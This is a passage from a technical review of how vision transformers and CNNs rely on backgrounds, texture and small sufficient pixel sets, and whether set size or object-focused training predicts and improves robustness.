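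The paper also reports higher values for the 12,458 images that at least one network labelled wrongly. For the supervised network, the M-TSI is 0.94 on these images, compared with 0.64 on the correctly labelled ones. But the A-TSI is slightly lower (0.51 compared with 0.54), and the increase in M-TSI comes mainly from small objects. For boxes of 81 to 120 tokens, the M-TSI is lower on the wrongly labelled images (0.57 compared with 0.62). Small objects are harder to recognise and also raise the M-TSI, so the overall difference is weak evidence that background cues cause the errors.

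Removing single tokens misses repeated evidence, which is the method's most serious weakness. If one patch of snow is removed, the husky is still standing in a snowfield. Each snow token therefore has almost no influence, and both indices can be low even when the snow decides the label. A medical example shows that tokens with no visible influence at first can matter a great deal together. Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak (2025), in *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models*, repeatedly removed the token whose removal hurt the prediction most from colonoscopy images until the label changed. In one image, a ViT's confidence that there was a polyp stayed at 0.99 through the first eight removals, then fell to 0.44 by the twentieth.

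In the same polyp study, a network pretrained with MAE and one trained from scratch sometimes relied on tokens medically irrelevant to the polyp. Kang and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned three ViTs to classify invasive breast masses in mammograms, counting the breast as the object. The influential tokens lay in breast tissue in images with low indices, but in images with high indices some lay outside the breast, for example on fatty tissue of the chest. These images show that a ViT can respond to irrelevant tissue, but not how often it does so or whether its diagnosis would change if the chest looked different.

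### Does a ViT use the background or store information there?

Some background tokens closely resemble a ViT's summary of the whole image. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, compare each patch's final vector $x_p$ with the final CLS vector $q$:

$$S_p = \frac{x_p \cdot q}{\lVert x_p \rVert\, \lVert q \rVert}$$

This *patch score* is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For a ResNet, which has no CLS token, $q$ is the average of the vectors at all positions. The researchers then check how often the highest-scoring patch lies inside the object's box, using validation images with one annotated object.

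| Training | ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4% | 42.7% |
| DINO, without labels | 71.1% | 45.3% |
| Matching images with text | 53.9% | 39.8% |

Shi and colleagues call the ViT's behaviour "lazy aggregation". They argue that because the network has only one label for the whole image and many more background patches than object patches, it uses the background as a shortcut to represent the image. The pattern appears early in training on ImageNet, and the ViT's score stayed at about 42% to 44% even as its accuracy rose.

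However, their own masking test suggests that the ViT does not need what those patches show. Masking the highest-scoring half of the patches in the input image hardly changed accuracy. They could mask up to 70% without lowering accuracy, and in some cases it rose by about one percentage point. Masking the *lowest*-scoring 70% reduced accuracy by up to 60%. If the ViT had recognised a husky mainly by the snow in its high-scoring patches, masking them should have made it misclassify the image.

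A better explanation is that the background tokens store information about the object. Attention mixes information between patches, so the final token for a patch of sky can contain information about the bird beside it. Shi and colleagues themselves conclude that information from the object spreads into the background. This makes it harder to locate the object from the final tokens, but it isn't a shortcut in the sense of a rule that fails when the background changes.

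Two of their experiments fit this explanation. In one, they trained a small ViT whose patches could attend only to others within a small window, which gave object information fewer ways to reach the background. The highest-scoring patch then lay on the object in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%. ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so exchanging information between distant patches is evidently useful. In the other, larger patches, which leave fewer background tokens, raised that share from 44% to 52% and lowered accuracy from 62% to 55%.

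The DINO results also suggest that similarity and influence differ. In the token-removal test, DINO's object tokens had much more influence than the background, yet the patch most similar to CLS is on the object less than half the time. The comparison with ResNets is not quite fair, because a ResNet's summary is an average of the vectors it is compared with. Positions with strong features, which may well be on the object, pull that average towards themselves. A random patch would also score well on this test, since its chance of landing in the box equals the box's average share of the image, and many ImageNet boxes are large.

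In the masking test, Shi and colleagues covered the patches in the image, so blank tokens probably stayed in the sequence and could still store information about the object. The ViT may therefore need those tokens for storage but not need what the patches show. Results with *registers*, extra tokens that give a ViT another place for global information, don't resolve this question. Registers removed the unusually large vectors that ViTs often produce in the background, but the highest-scoring patch was on the object slightly less often than before, in 41.5% of images. Dropping the high-scoring tokens altogether would be a better test.

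### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut fails when a correlation changes, so the most direct test is to create a correlation and then remove it. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) pasted a white 4 × 4 pixel square into every training image, at a position that depended on the class. They used four datasets of small images, including CIFAR-10, where the square covers 1.6% of the image. This is the small, non-core case from the table at the start. They then compared each network's accuracy on test images with and without the squares.

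Accuracy was nearly perfect with the squares and fell sharply without them. The drop was largest for ViTs, smaller for networks built only from fully connected layers, and smallest for CNNs. Longer training and higher learning rates, which make a network change faster during training, both increased the reliance on the squares. Suhail and Sethi also reconstructed the training images from the trained networks. The reconstructions from ViTs showed mostly the planted pattern, while those from CNNs kept more of the real objects.

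The ViT's position embeddings may explain the difference, because they encode where the square is, whereas a convolutional filter responds to it the same way everywhere. If this is right, ViTs without position embeddings should be less vulnerable. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) report in the results of *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* that such ViTs came much closer to CNNs, but they write in the abstract that these ViTs ignored the real image features almost entirely, so the explanation remains uncertain.

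This test is extreme because the square predicted the label perfectly, so a network could reach zero training error without learning anything about the objects. Real backgrounds are sometimes misleading, so learning about the object can reduce training error. Suhail and Sethi also describe no pretraining, which matters more than architecture when the correlation has exceptions.

### Birds on the wrong background

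The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. A model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show the bird on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, a model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. A model that uses only the background would average 95% on data like the training set, but its worst-group accuracy would be close to zero.

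Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned transformers and CNNs (BiT models, which are enlarged ResNets) on this dataset. Models of each type had been pretrained on either ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images) or the ordinary ImageNet (1.3 million). They also made 11,788 pairs of pictures, each pair showing the same bird on water and on land. The table's last column gives the share of correct answers that stayed the same when the background changed.

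| Model | Type | Pretraining images | Average accuracy | Worst group | Same answer on new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Transformer | 12.8 million | 96.8% | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 12.8 million | 96.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| ViT-Ti | Transformer | 12.8 million | 89.5% | 71.7% | 77.6% |
| BiT-R50x3 | CNN | 12.8 million | 94.9% | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| BiT-R50x1 | CNN | 12.8 million | 92.1% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
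| DeiT-B | Transformer | 1.3 million | 85.9% | 44.6% | 71.9% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 1.3 million | 84.5% | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| BiT-R50x3 | CNN | 1.3 million | 87.0% | 60.3% | 77.8% |
| BiT-R50x1 | CNN | 1.3 million | 86.3% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the transformers ViT-S or DeiT-S and the CNN BiT-R50x1, which all have 22 to 24 million parameters. In the worst group, the transformer is 10 percentage points more accurate than the CNN with the larger pretraining set, but 17 points less accurate with the smaller one. Its accuracy with the smaller set is 46.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was relying more on the background than on the bird in that group. The larger set raised the transformer's worst-group accuracy by 39 points and the CNN's by 12.

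Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to a CNN's built-in assumptions, which make up for missing data. A transformer has fewer of them, so it needs pretraining to learn features good enough to tell the birds apart. This explanation is plausible, but DeiT's training images were also altered more heavily, which may have contributed to the gap.

The transformers' advantage is also smaller on the pairs of pictures, which test the effect of the background more directly. ViT-B's prediction stayed the same for 93.9% of the pairs and the large BiT's for 92.9%, although their worst-group accuracies differ by almost nine points. The gap may be smaller because the paired test counts only birds the model had already labelled correctly, which leaves out many of the hard ones. The smallest transformer, ViT-Ti, scored lower on both measures than the two CNNs with the same pretraining.

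Ghosal and colleagues found a larger difference between the models on scenes of water and land with no birds. They measured how well each model's scores separated these scenes from real test images. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, ViT-B reached 91% and the large BiT 59%. A model that relies on the background would tend to score an empty lake much like a lake with a duck on it. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise grey hair and most grey-haired people in the training set are men, ViT-B's lead over the large BiT in the worst group was smaller, at about four points.

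Even a well-pretrained transformer needs some exceptions to the shortcut to learn from. When Ghosal and colleagues removed more and more images of waterbirds on land from the training set, both ViTs and BiTs got worse. With 90% of these images gone, the smaller BiT's accuracy was close to chance, while ViT-S declined more slowly. This fits the results with planted squares, where there were no exceptions and ViTs relied heavily on the shortcut.

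The role of attention is less clear. When Ghosal and colleagues limited each patch of a fine-tuned ViT-B to attending to nearby patches, worst-group accuracy fell steadily, and they conclude that long-range attention protects against reliance on the background. But they imposed the limit only at test time, on a network trained without it, so any result that depended on long-range attention would have worsened. A network trained with the limit from the start would be a better test. Shi and colleagues trained one, but measured only its ImageNet accuracy and the position of its highest-scoring patch.

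### New backgrounds for ImageNet objects

Waterbirds has two labels and an artificial correlation. ImageNet-9, a benchmark with nine broad classes of ImageNet objects, tests the correlations that come with ordinary photographs. One of its test sets places each object on a background from another image of the same class, and a second uses a background from a random class. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, collected these results:

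| Model | Original images | Random-class background | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% | 84.6% | 11.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 97.3% | 87.4% | 9.9 |
| ViT-B | 97.9% | 87.9% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L | 98.0% | 89.4% | 8.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 98.1% | 87.1% | 11.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8.1 |

Both types of model lose about a tenth of their accuracy, and the larger network of each type loses less. Part of the loss comes from cutting and pasting, but this also affects the images with a same-class background, so comparing the two pasted sets removes most of the effect. The remaining gap is 4.7 points for ResNet-152 and about 4.6 for ViT-B, so the architecture makes hardly any difference on this test.

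Pretraining without labels has a mixed effect. After fine-tuning, DINOv2, a later and larger-scale version of DINO, reached 95.8% accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds, more than any of the earlier methods designed to resist such correlations in the comparison by Aniraj and colleagues. On ImageNet-9, however, the base-sized DINOv2 has a gap of 6.0 points, larger than that of the supervised ViT-B. Good general features may help a model learn from the few birds on the wrong background, but they may also represent the background well enough for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs to use it.

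The training objective seems to matter little. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ViT-B/16 encoders trained on the same images and captions with different objectives. With a simple classifier on top of each frozen encoder, accuracy fell by 17.2, 18.1 and 18.7 points when the background came from a random class. These drops are larger than those in the table, but the classifiers also differ, so the comparison does not show that training on captions increases reliance on the background.

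A classifier's average accuracy over random pairings of objects and backgrounds can hide lower accuracy on particular pairings. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut eight kinds of objects from photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of backgrounds. Li used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers, which included CNNs, transformers and hybrids, to find the hardest way to pair objects with backgrounds, then tested the other 20 on new photographs. To exclude models that the pasting itself disturbed, Li also pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and removed the six test models whose accuracy changed. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one, and all 14 did worse on the hardest pairing.

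Most of the loss came from aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. In the half of the models used to choose the pairing, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower in front of clouds. For dogs, no background lowered accuracy by more than about 2 points. How much a classifier depends on the background can therefore vary greatly between classes.

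An aeroplane may also be harder to see against a building because windows and edges could hide its outline, which would be a problem of clutter rather than a shortcut. Rarity alone does not explain the result, since buildings appear in 37% of the aeroplane photographs in the collection Li used, although the proportion in ImageNet may differ. Knowing which wrong labels the models gave would help to distinguish clutter from a shortcut. If they called the aeroplane a bus, the building may have suggested a street, whereas errors spread over many classes would point to clutter.

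Models trained on more data again had smaller drops. The 15 test models trained on ImageNet alone scored 7.2 points lower on the hardest pairing than on average over all backgrounds, and the five with additional data scored 4.6 points lower. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy also had smaller drops. Five models are too few to separate the effect of the data from that of accuracy, size or design.

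### Shape, texture and colour

A model can ignore the background and still use a shortcut on the object, like the networks that labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise that test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The artificial texture had an advantage because it covered the background as well as the object, and it often contained pieces of the shape of the object it came from. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

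Burgert and colleagues instead remove one kind of information at a time. They disturb shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They reduce texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and they remove colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of models sorted 800 ImageNet photographs into 16 categories. The table shows what share of their original accuracy they kept after each change.

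| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP's ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

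Modern training, with more varied image alterations and a longer schedule, raised ResNet50's result on the 6 × 6 shuffle from 28% to 62%, the largest difference in the table between two models with the same architecture. An ordinary ViT reached 64%, but it has more than three times as many parameters. DeiT and Swin did better than ConvNeXt, but they are about three times its size. CLIP's ViT came closest to people on nearly every test. Training doesn't explain all the differences between models, since some small CNNs with modern training kept less than a quarter of their accuracy.

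Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs depend mostly on local shape, not on texture. The texture result needs some care because, by their own measures, the filter removes only about half of the fine detail. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet50 classified them with high confidence, which may favour networks that resemble it. Some modern training methods hide or rearrange parts of images, so the networks may have been trained on pictures a little like the shuffled ones.

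A high score on the shuffling test may also mean that a network hardly uses the arrangement of an image's parts. A 6 × 6 grid leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide, each larger than four of a ViT's patches, so a dog's eye or a stretch of fur can survive inside one. A network that keeps its accuracy must be able to recognise the dog from these separate pieces. Most networks did far worse than people on the outline fragments described earlier, which can only be recognised from their arrangement. A transformer that matches human accuracy on shuffled photographs may therefore still recognise objects differently from the way people do.

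## Does a smaller sufficient part mean a less reliable prediction?

A small sufficient set can be a bad or a good sign. A few misleading pixels may have been enough to produce the label, or the object may be so clear that any piece of it would be enough. Two studies compared the sets for correct and incorrect predictions and got opposite results.

Carter and colleagues expected errors to be more common when the sufficient set of pixels was small, because their volunteers recognised very little in small sets. On CIFAR-10, all three of their networks did have smaller sets for misclassified images, where the set is the pixels that suffice for the wrong label. This held at every confidence threshold the researchers tried, and also for 2,000 images from CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and other distortions to the test images.

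Kelly and colleagues found the reverse on their 500 labelled ImageNet images. All fifteen models had larger sets for their errors, by 1.1 to 5.1 percentage points. The table shows one model from each family:

| Model | Average set, correct | Average set, incorrect | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-Giant | 5.2% | 6.5% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 7.5% | 12.2% | 4.7 |
| ViT-Large | 9.8% | 11.1% | 1.3 |
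| ResNet152-D | 13.0% | 15.5% | 2.5 |
| Inception V3 | 23.1% | 27.1% | 4.0 |

The less accurate models make more errors and have larger sets overall, so pooling all the predictions would exaggerate the difference. After controlling for the model, Kelly and colleagues estimate it at 2.6 points, with a standard error of 0.4. On the 50 images from Caltech-256 they estimate 3.3 points, but the fifteen models made only about 37 errors in total on those images. Their reported standard error for this estimate, 0.01%, is implausibly small for so few errors.

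### What could reverse the result

| | Carter and colleagues | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10, ten labels | ImageNet, 1,000 labels |
| Criterion | Fixed confidence | Same label |
| Images included | Those that reach the threshold | All |
| Hidden pixels | Average colour | Zero after preprocessing |
| Search | Single pixels | Regions, then pixels |
| Models | Three CNNs | Nine CNNs, six transformers |
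| Sets for errors | Smaller | Larger |

The baselines are nearly the same, so they are unlikely to be the cause. Transformers aren't the cause either, because all nine CNNs in the ImageNet study also have larger sets for their wrong predictions.

The choice of images could matter more. With a threshold of 0.99, the CIFAR-10 study includes an error only if the network was almost certain of the wrong label. Suppose that correct predictions need 6% of the image. Suppose also that 70% of errors are hesitant and need 12% because the evidence is weak, while 30% are confident and need only 3% because one misleading detail is enough. Errors then have larger sets on average (9.3%), but the confident errors alone have smaller ones. However, a lower threshold includes more hesitant errors, and Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for errors at every threshold they used, so this explanation is probably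 incomplete.

They also point out that the networks were less confident on the misclassified images they included. Lower confidence should make a set larger, because the search can remove fewer pixels before the confidence falls below the threshold. They conclude that overall confidence can't explain the smaller sets.

Conflicting evidence could explain both the lower confidence and the smaller sets. In a classifier with two labels, a confidence of 0.99 requires a score difference of 4.6 points. In a misclassified image, a few pixels might add 8 points for the wrong label while the true object subtracts 3, which leaves 5 points and a confidence of 0.993. A search over single pixels can keep the few misleading ones and hide the object. In a correctly classified image, 10 points might be spread evenly over all the pixels, so the confidence is higher but the search has to keep nearly half of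 them.

If the misleading pixels in the misclassified picture lay among pixels of the true object, the large rectangles ReX starts with would contain both. ReX might then need a larger area before the network predicted the wrong label. The difference between the two searches could therefore reverse the result even on the same images. Running both searches on one network would test this.

The labels may also affect how set size relates to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, set size varies considerably with the predicted class. A network that needs very few pixels to predict "frog" may also predict it too often, and many of its errors would then have small sets. On ImageNet, errors often involve two similar classes, and the model may need more detail to choose between them. Some ImageNet labels are also wrong, so a few correct predictions are counted as errors, which probably makes the measured difference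 between correct and incorrect predictions too small.

### Comparing one model with another

Across the fifteen ImageNet models, those with smaller sets on average tend to be more accurate. The rank correlation between average set size and accuracy, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.79. This correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a given model's errors have smaller sets than its correct predictions.

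Most of this correlation comes from the gap between two groups. The ResNets and Inceptions are 80% to 84% accurate and have the largest sets, with one exception among the standard ViTs. The newer models are 87% to 90% accurate. The order within each group is unreliable, because accuracy measured on 500 images has a margin of error of about three points. Differences in model size and pretraining could also improve accuracy and shrink the sets independently.

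Ensembles of several networks have larger sufficient sets and higher accuracy than single networks. Carter and colleagues averaged the class scores of five ResNet18 networks, which raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1% to 77.0% on the distorted images. They suggest that an ensemble requires several independent signals at once, and that this explains both its larger sets and its higher accuracy.

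Averaging would make the ensemble's sufficient sets larger even if the evidence in them were no better. Suppose that each of five networks gives a label 10 points for its own small set of pixels and nothing for the other networks' sets. If only one network's set is visible, the average is 2 points and the confidence is 0.88. Two sets raise the confidence to 0.98, and a third raises it above 0.99. If 0.99 is the threshold, the ensemble's sufficient set is therefore three times as large as any member's. The ensemble's higher accuracy has a different explanation, which is that the five networks make different mistakes that partly cancel out.

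Carter and colleagues don't compare their single networks by set size because the confidence scores are not calibrated. When they recalibrated these networks, the sets grew on average, although every predicted label stayed the same. A network can therefore need a larger set to reach a fixed threshold just because its confidence scores are lower. The same caution should apply to their ensembles.

They also tried *input dropout*, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. This made the sets larger too. Carter and colleagues recommend it for high-stakes uses, along with ensembles, because it greatly improved accuracy on distorted images at a small cost on clean ones. But they also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a collection of 2,000 new photographs gathered in much the same way as CIFAR-10, and there it did harm:

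| Network | Training | CIFAR-10 | Distorted images | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | Ordinary | 92.5% | 69.4% | 84.0% |
| ResNet20 | Input dropout | 91.0% | 75.5% | 81.9% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| ResNet18 | Input dropout | 94.2% | 80.4% | 86.3% |
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 93.7% | 74.1% | 86.2% |
| VGG16 | Input dropout | 91.1% | 80.4% | 81.0% |

Input dropout raised accuracy on the distorted images by five to six points and lowered it on the new photographs by two to five. Missing pixels are a kind of noise, so the networks may have had practice with damaged images. Carter and colleagues think the dropout disrupts the spurious patterns behind overinterpretation. If so, the networks should also have done better on the new photographs. Larger sufficient sets came with higher accuracy on the distorted images but lower accuracy on the new photographs,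 so their size alone is a poor guide to robustness.

### Counting separate sets

An image may contain one sufficient set of pixels or several that don't overlap. In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) counted these sets. Their program hides pixels by replacing them with the average colour, and counts a set as sufficient if the model still predicts the same label. It first divides the image into sixteen regions that follow its colours and edges, and hides the region whose removal changes the predicted class's score least. It then divides what is left into smaller regions and repeats this until hiding any one of them would change the label. The pixels still visible form one *minimal sufficient view*. The program then hides that view in the original image and searches for another, stopping when the remaining pixels no longer produce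 the label.

A photograph of a cat had six such views for ResNet-101, a CNN. They included each eye with some of the striped face, each ear, and the stripes on the body. Hiding all six changed the label from "Egyptian cat" to "lycaenid", a butterfly.

The number of views was closely related to accuracy. These are the results for ResNet-101 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

| Separate views found | Accuracy |
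|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% |
| 2 | 80.8% |
| 3 | 86.5% |
| 5 | 90.5% |
| 10 or more | 93.7% |

Most of the improvement comes with the second view. A different way of dividing the image gave slightly higher accuracies and the same pattern.

Having several separate sufficient sets could matter more than the size of any one set, for two reasons. The first is that they protect the prediction when part of the image is hidden. Kelly and Chockler prove that in a monotonic classifier, where showing more pixels never destroys a label that fewer pixels already produced, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. So if a picture has six separate sufficient sets, hiding pixels can change the label only if at least one pixel is hidden from each of the six. One large set doesn't give this protection, because hiding a single pixel of a minimal set can be enough to make it insufficient.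 Real networks aren't monotonic, as the ladybug whose label changed to newt showed, so for them this protection is a tendency and not a guarantee.

The second reason is that independent evidence is more convincing. Suppose a detail such as a cat-like ear appears in 60% of cat pictures and 10% of other pictures. Finding one multiplies the odds of "cat" by six, and finding three unrelated details that are each this informative multiplies them by 216. But two ears are related, and so are two patches of the same snowfield. Three patches of snow could count as three views for "husky", and all three would mislead the network in the same way.

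Kawano and colleagues connect their results to a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in which each class has several features, such as the headlights, windows and wheels of a car. According to the theory, ensembles and distillation both improve accuracy if the data have this structure. Kawano and colleagues extend the idea to ordinary single networks.

They also compared fourteen ImageNet models, including three with transformer designs. Across these models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the average number of views and 0.50 with average confidence. Counting views needs no labels, so they suggest using the count to choose between models. The revised version of the paper, *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024), adds that the count is less affected by overfitting than confidence is.

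The advantage of views over confidence is less consistent on other data. For models fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images with 100 classes, the correlation was 0.58 for views and 0.14 for confidence. On 75 distorted versions of ImageNet, with one CNN and one ViT, the correlation was 0.92 for views, 0.86 for confidence, and 0.89 for the margin between the two highest confidences.

The number and size of the sets are also linked, because separate sets have to fit into one image. An image has room for at most four sets that each cover 25% of it, or twenty that each cover 5%. If a model has many separate sets in an image, they must therefore be fairly small. This agrees with the ReX results, both within and between models, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that small sets are generally a sign of unreliable predictions.

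These results don't establish that using more views causes higher accuracy, because a large, clear object leaves room for more views and is also easier to recognise. Among the pictures that ResNet-101 labelled "pizza", those with more than five views were typical pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings. Those with one view included pizzas without sauce or toppings and some pictures of other things. Comparing images with objects of similar size would remove part of this effect. Between models, the number of views may also partly reflect how well each model handles images with parts greyed out, as set size may with ReX.

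### Set size as a warning signal

Kelly and colleagues propose checking each new classification by comparing the size of the image's set with set sizes from earlier correct and incorrect predictions. They acknowledge that the small difference between those two groups may limit the check's practical value.

How well such a check works depends on how much the sizes vary. Kelly and colleagues give no standard deviations, but their standard error allows a rough estimate. The fifteen models made 7,500 predictions, of which about 1,026 were wrong. If the predictions were independent and varied equally in both groups, the standard deviation would be

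$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{6474} + \frac{1}{1026}}} \approx 12 \text{ points}$$

The difference of 2.6 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the distributions were bell-shaped, the two groups would overlap by about 91%, and a randomly chosen incorrect prediction would have a larger set than a randomly chosen correct one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A check on a single model could do better, because some of that variation comes from mixing models with large and small sets. Suppose the standard deviation for correct predictions is 60% of the average, as it was for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and the check flags every set larger than the model's average for errors. For 1,000 predictions, this gives roughly:

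| Model | Errors | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 100 | 50 | 371 | 12% |
| EVA-Giant | 106 | 53 | 303 | 15% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 120 | 60 | 130 | 32% |

For ViT-Large, a flagged prediction is hardly more likely to be wrong than any other. The check is more useful for ConvNeXt-V2 Large, although the average for its errors comes from only 60 images. Real set sizes are probably skewed, with a few very large sets, so these figures are only rough estimates.

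A set that only has to keep the label also doesn't show how confident the model is. *Abductive explanations*, a stricter kind of sufficient set, guarantee the label for every possible value of the remaining inputs. Even so, *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the model's confidence can differ greatly between two inputs that share such an explanation. Confidence on the full image requires no extra computation, while ReX takes several seconds per image. Set size would be worth that time only if it separated right from wrong predictions among images with the same confidence.

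There is better evidence for a warning signal from a different kind of sufficient set. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do not hide the other pixels. They look for a set $A$ that guarantees the label as long as every pixel outside it changes by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for all } i \notin A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{same label}$$

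A program proves this from the network's equations for all such changes at once. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, with $\epsilon$ at 5%, the sets averaged 177 of the 784 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones.

Under this definition, it makes sense that a larger set is a sign of a less reliable prediction. If a prediction is close to changing, small alterations in many places could change it, so the program has to hold more pixels fixed. ReX and SIS sets depend instead on how the network responds to a mostly blank image, so these results don't apply to them.

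Wu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to detect errors from set size and confidence together. It was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs. But half of the examples were errors, far more than in ordinary use. The digit network is about 94% accurate, making about 62 errors in 1,000 predictions. If the detector were equally good at recognising right and wrong predictions, it would flag about 51 of those errors along with 169 correct predictions, so fewer than one in four flagged predictions would be wrong.

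Set size was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues gave a digit-recognition network pictures of traffic signs or CIFAR-10 objects. In random pairs of an unfamiliar picture and a digit, the unfamiliar picture had the larger set 98% of the time for traffic signs and 93% for CIFAR-10. Set size did better than confidence in both cases. However, telling a photograph from a handwritten digit is an easy version of the problem, and the networks are tiny (one has just two hidden layers of ten units).

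*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) also finds that larger sets often accompany wrong predictions, and suggests using set size to measure uncertainty. It studies networks that compare parts of an image with learned examples, and its sets consist of facts about these comparisons instead of pixels.

Wu and colleagues also trained a digit network on deliberately misleading images, which raised its accuracy on such images from 24% to 83% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by about one percentage point. The network's sets for correctly labelled ordinary digits shrank from 177 pixels to 128. Input dropout also improved results on altered images and slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary ones, but it made the sets larger.

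## Does training a model to use the object make it more robust?

Most of the evidence so far compares finished models, which differ in many ways at once. A more direct test is to train a single model to rely on the object. If relying on the wrong parts of an image causes errors, this training should reduce those errors on unfamiliar kinds of images. The benefit should be largest where backgrounds are misleading and smallest where there is hardly any background.

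### Training the relevance map

Chefer and colleagues ran this test on seven vision transformers. They start from a *relevance map*, a heat map of how much each patch contributes to the score of a class. In every attention layer, they multiply each attention weight in $A$ by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. They then keep the positive products and average them over the attention heads:

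$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big((\nabla A \odot A)^+\big)$$

An attention weight therefore counts only if strengthening it would raise the score. To combine the layers, they start with a matrix $R$ in which each token is relevant only to itself, and update it once per layer:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

The row of $R$ that belongs to the CLS token gives the relevance $r$ of every patch. Since $r$ depends smoothly on the network's parameters, gradient descent can change the network until its map looks different. With a mask $S$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the training loss is

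$$0.8\,\big[\,2\,\mathrm{MSE}(r \odot (1-S),\, 0) + 0.3\,\mathrm{MSE}(r \odot S,\, 1)\big] + 0.2\,\mathrm{CE}(p, \hat{c})$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The first term pushes the relevance of the background towards 0, and the second pushes the relevance of the object towards 1. The object term has a low weight because it rewards equal relevance everywhere on the object, although some parts are more informative than others. The last term is the cross-entropy (CE) between the network's confidences $p$ and its predicted label $\hat{c}$, so it makes the network more confident in the answer it already gives. Chefer and colleagues added this term because accuracy fell sharply when they trained on the relevance terms alone.

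The training set has only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, and the network goes through them 50 times. The masks come either from people or from TokenCut, a program that finds objects without labels. These are the accuracies for ViT-B:

| Test images | Before | After, human masks | After, automatic masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5% | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that standard models get wrong) | 16.0% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
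| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | 35.1% | 42.2% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and sculptures) | 33.8% | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 35.4% | 36.2% | 35.8% |

As predicted, training with human masks raises accuracy by seven or eight points on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but by less than one point on drawings, which often have a plain background or none. The choice of classes hardly matters, since ViT-B averaged 23.6% on ImageNet-A, with a standard deviation of 0.7, when Chefer and colleagues repeated the training with three random sets of 500 classes. Across all seven models, human masks raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and lowered it by an average of 0.8 on ImageNet.

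In the token-removal test described earlier, a network pretrained with DINO depended less on the background than a supervised one, so it should gain less from being trained to use the object. With automatic masks, a DINO network gained 2.7 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on ObjectNet, about half as much as DeiT-B, which has the same architecture. This compares only one pair of networks, and the DINO network started from higher accuracy.

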